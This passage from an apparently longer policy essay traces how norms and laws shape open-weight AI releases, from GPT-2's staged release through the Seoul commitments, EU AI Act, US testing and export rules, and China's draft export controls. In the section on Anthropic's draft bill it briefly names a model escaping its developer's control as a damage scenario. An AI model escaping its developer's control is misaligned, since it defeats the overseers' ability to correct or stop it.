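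| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Set risk thresholds and stop if a model cannot stay below them | New safety policies, but no clear case of withheld weights |

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version with 124 million. It feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam and to impersonate others. It published versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

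OpenAI had chosen to release GPT-2 in stages, and other developers had to decide whether to follow the same policy. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted staged releases of their own. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a copy and planned to publish it, but held it back after talking to OpenAI's staff. Then two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 and argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text.

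Leahy followed the principle of conformity, while the Brown graduates acted as the unilateralist's curse predicts. The graduates were probably right about the danger, since GPT-2 was too weak to do the damage people had feared. The staged release still delayed public access to OpenAI's full model, but six months after it began, the graduates released their own version on a modest budget.

OpenAI then avoided the question in 2020 by selling access to GPT-3 without releasing the weights. Its next open-weight language models were the two gpt-oss models of August 2025. State of AI places their reasoning near that of OpenAI's closed o4-mini.

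The dispute over GPT-2 also prompted work at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Its 2021 recommendations asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work, research leaders to review those harms earlier, and conferences to consider them in peer review. The recommendations may have produced more thoughtful papers, but a researcher could follow all of them, describe a model's dangers candidly and still publish its weights immediately.

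In May 2022 Percy Liang and three colleagues at Stanford objected that every developer was inventing its own release policy. They proposed that developers announce which models were available for study, and that researchers apply with a plan for managing the risks. A review board would judge the applications. Three months later Stability AI and its partners published Stable Diffusion's weights, which allowed anyone to study that model without a board's approval.

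Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs issued their joint principles in June 2022. All three sold access to language models, and most of the principles described how that business already worked. The companies would publish terms of use, filter content, watch for abuse and document their models' weaknesses. Anthropic and Google Cloud were among the organisations that supported the principles. The principles set no conditions for publishing model weights, so Cohere and AI21 did not break them by publishing some in 2024, and neither did OpenAI in 2025.

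The commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more demanding. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set beforehand. The signatories included developers of open models, such as Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. They also promised to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies that March. Several had published them just before the deadline, which suggests that without the promise they would have published later or not at all.

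Releases that the promise changed are harder to find, because each company set its own thresholds and decided whether its models had crossed them. Meta published Llama 4 two months after its framework appeared, without the public assessment the framework seemed to call for. Z.ai was not among METR's twelve but later published GLM-5.2. Anthropic signed in Seoul and later dropped its commitment to stop even if other developers continued. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which publish many of the strongest open weights, never signed.

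A newer agreement includes more of the developers a common rule would need. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. It brought Amodei together with Huang and Zuckerberg, and consists largely of voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external auditors by December 31. Neither auditors nor "Pacing the Frontier", a joint letter about the speed of development, can settle when a company should publish weights. But auditors could tell rivals whether a company is keeping its promises, which no earlier norm provided for.

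### Europe's exemption

Laws can impose the penalties that voluntary norms lack, but most of the relevant ones treat open models more gently than closed ones.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Fewer documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Rescinded in May 2025 | No control on published weights |
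| US testing framework | Complete since August 2026, voluntary | Exempt |
| Chinese export controls | Draft, with compulsory registration in the meantime | No control on models already public, automatic licences for open-source exports |

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model normally has to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from this requirement if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

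The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft, though protection from theft has little effect once anyone can download the weights.

The exemption probably has more influence on licences than on decisions to publish. A company is unlikely to give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid some paperwork, but one that already plans to publish has a reason to choose a licence that qualifies. EU data protection rules have had a clearer effect on open weights. They were the main reason Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle pictures as well as text, from the EU in 2024, though people elsewhere could still download them.

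### America's lighter rules for open models

American officials have used their strongest powers on closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. No other measure described here changed what the public could use as quickly. The requirement had this effect because the models were on computers that Anthropic controlled.

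Export law gives officials much less power over open weights. The January 2025 rule controlled the weights of advanced closed models but excluded published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the government's explanation that the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the strongest published one, so each stronger open release would have loosened the controls on other developers, much as DeepSeek's tiers do.

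CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* noted that the rule had another side effect, giving governments that disliked American export controls a reason to favour open models. If a developer trained an advanced model on American-controlled hardware, the weights came under those controls unless the developer made them public. The US government withdrew the rule after four months, so it provides little evidence of whether those governments would have favoured open models.

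The current testing programme began with an executive order of June 2, 2026. Companies may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The final text also rules out interpreting the programme as a licensing system. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, David Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because labs could comply without delaying their releases. That benefits business, but it also means the programme will seldom affect when a model comes out.

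Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the voluntary US tests measure only how well a model can hack. On August 4, officials told leading American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be tested, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) describe the exemption similarly in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. More than a month later, the White House had still not published the testing framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

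One argument for the exemption is that the government cannot make Moonshot join a voluntary American programme, and can test Kimi K3 without permission once the weights are published. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also wants to support American open-source AI, and said that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. But testing after publication comes too late to stop the release, and nobody can withdraw the exempt models, whereas developers can still correct the models that the framework covers.

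The programme therefore cannot have changed any open release, and its effect on closed ones is doubtful. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to government testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed before the order appeared. For these five companies, the programme mainly formalised existing practice.

Congress may go further. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which they say would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a covered model before its first release. The act's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, has also introduced a bill to keep Chinese open-weight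 models off government devices, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Mandatory review before publication would be the first American rule that could stop an open release. It would be easiest to enforce on American developers, so Meta might have to wait two months to release a model while a comparable Chinese one was already available.

### The testing proposals Amodei welcomed

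In his July post, Amodei wrote that mandatory testing for both open and closed models was close to a consensus. He cited recent industry proposals but did not name them.

OpenAI's June 2026 strategy paper, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", is the most likely source of the support Amodei cited. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI asked for binding national rules and independent audits. Under its proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would have to test the most powerful models before release. Anthropic's own framework from the same month also fits, but Amodei was probably citing other companies' support.

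OpenAI repeated the request in September, when it asked Congress for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and checks that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). By then it had also signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. A company can support both without contradiction if it accepts that some open models will fail the tests.

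Two leading sellers of closed models agree, but that is not yet an industry consensus. The Decoder points out that mandatory review would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese open models out of the American market. The proposals may still be right, but the sellers' commercial interest in them gives Chinese developers and American startups a reason for distrust.

The draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress would apply to open and closed models alike, but the government would find it harder to block an open one. It could block a model only by asking a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that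 escapes its developer's control. For a closed model, the government could go to court after the first warning signs. For an open one, it would have to win before publication, when it has the least evidence.

### China's draft export controls

China supplies many of the strongest open weights, so its rules could affect open release more than anyone else's. On October 16, 2026, its government proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of advanced models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

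- training that takes at least 10^26 computing operations;
- at least 2 trillion weights;
- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The first two can give opposite answers for the same model. Developers estimate the computation for training as about six operations for each weight in use and each token of text. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, from Alibaba, has 2.4 trillion weights, but as its name indicates, only about 95 billion of them work on any one token. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the total would be

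6 × (95 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

That is a sixth of the Chinese computing threshold, although the model easily exceeds the size limit. The same training run would exceed the European Union's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. If the model used all its weights on every token, the total would be about 4.3 × 10^26. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 by October 20, and that the largest had taken roughly 2 × 10^25. Without the size limit, the draft would have relied on the vague top-ten test to cover China's leading models.

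The draft treats open models more generously. It does not cover technology that is already public, and it would streamline exports that involve open-source AI, for example through automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) notes that access through websites and programming interfaces would also remain outside the controls.

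The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues, however, that even with automatic licences, officials are creating a veto while promising not to use it, and could narrow the automatic route later. It adds that a foreign company depends on the provider when it uses a Chinese model as a service but not when it has the weights, and the draft requires licences only for the weights. This reading is plausible because, although the commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, the same package covers solar panels and gene therapies.

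The comment period ended on November 15. Until final rules take effect, exporters must register covered transfers in advance. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing weights. In the short run, the draft could encourage open release, because the final rules could not restrict a large model that a company had already published.

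### Are open developers holding more back?

Signs of a change appeared before the draft. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The most restrictive option was a ban on publishing them. Nine days after Reuters revealed the meeting, President Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai in which he urged his audience to encourage open source and also called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans for AI.

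People have read too much into the first half of that speech. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* traces the official phrase about open source to a 2017 government plan, which predates the debate over language model weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to let developers publish basic models freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones within the country. In October, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, went further in "A Closing Door on Open Weights?", describing the export draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

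The companies' behaviour is more mixed. DeepSeek's tiers of December 2026 add an ethics review for its strongest open models, and Meta keeps its best models closed. But Alibaba moved towards openness in July, and Meta went back to publishing weights in August. This suggests that the largest open developers now decide model by model whether to publish, rather than publishing by default.

It is hard to credit any shared norm with this. Meta had its own competitive reasons. DeepSeek announced its policy seven weeks after the export draft and five months after the ministry's meeting with other Chinese companies. Official pressure may have influenced the policy, but so may DeepSeek's own view of what its models could do. A test will come when DeepSeek has a model that fails the review and a rival is about to publish a similar one.

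### Paying developers to publish

The Manhattan Institute proposes giving developers antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled open releases, which would change their incentives rather than appeal to their judgement. It objects that American open releases are voluntary, one-off events, so businesses cannot plan around them. Labs also keep their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

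If the protection is valuable enough, the trade would probably change what labs release more than any pledge has, because a lab that kept its weights closed would have to go without the protection. A lab that valued secrecy more would still decline the trade.

Finding models that suit the bargain is harder. They have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not so revealing that they help competitors copy a lab's best work. The institute believes such models exist but admits the range is narrow. As Chinese open models improve, American ones will have to be more capable to attract users, and eventually any model that capable may be too dangerous for the evaluators to allow.
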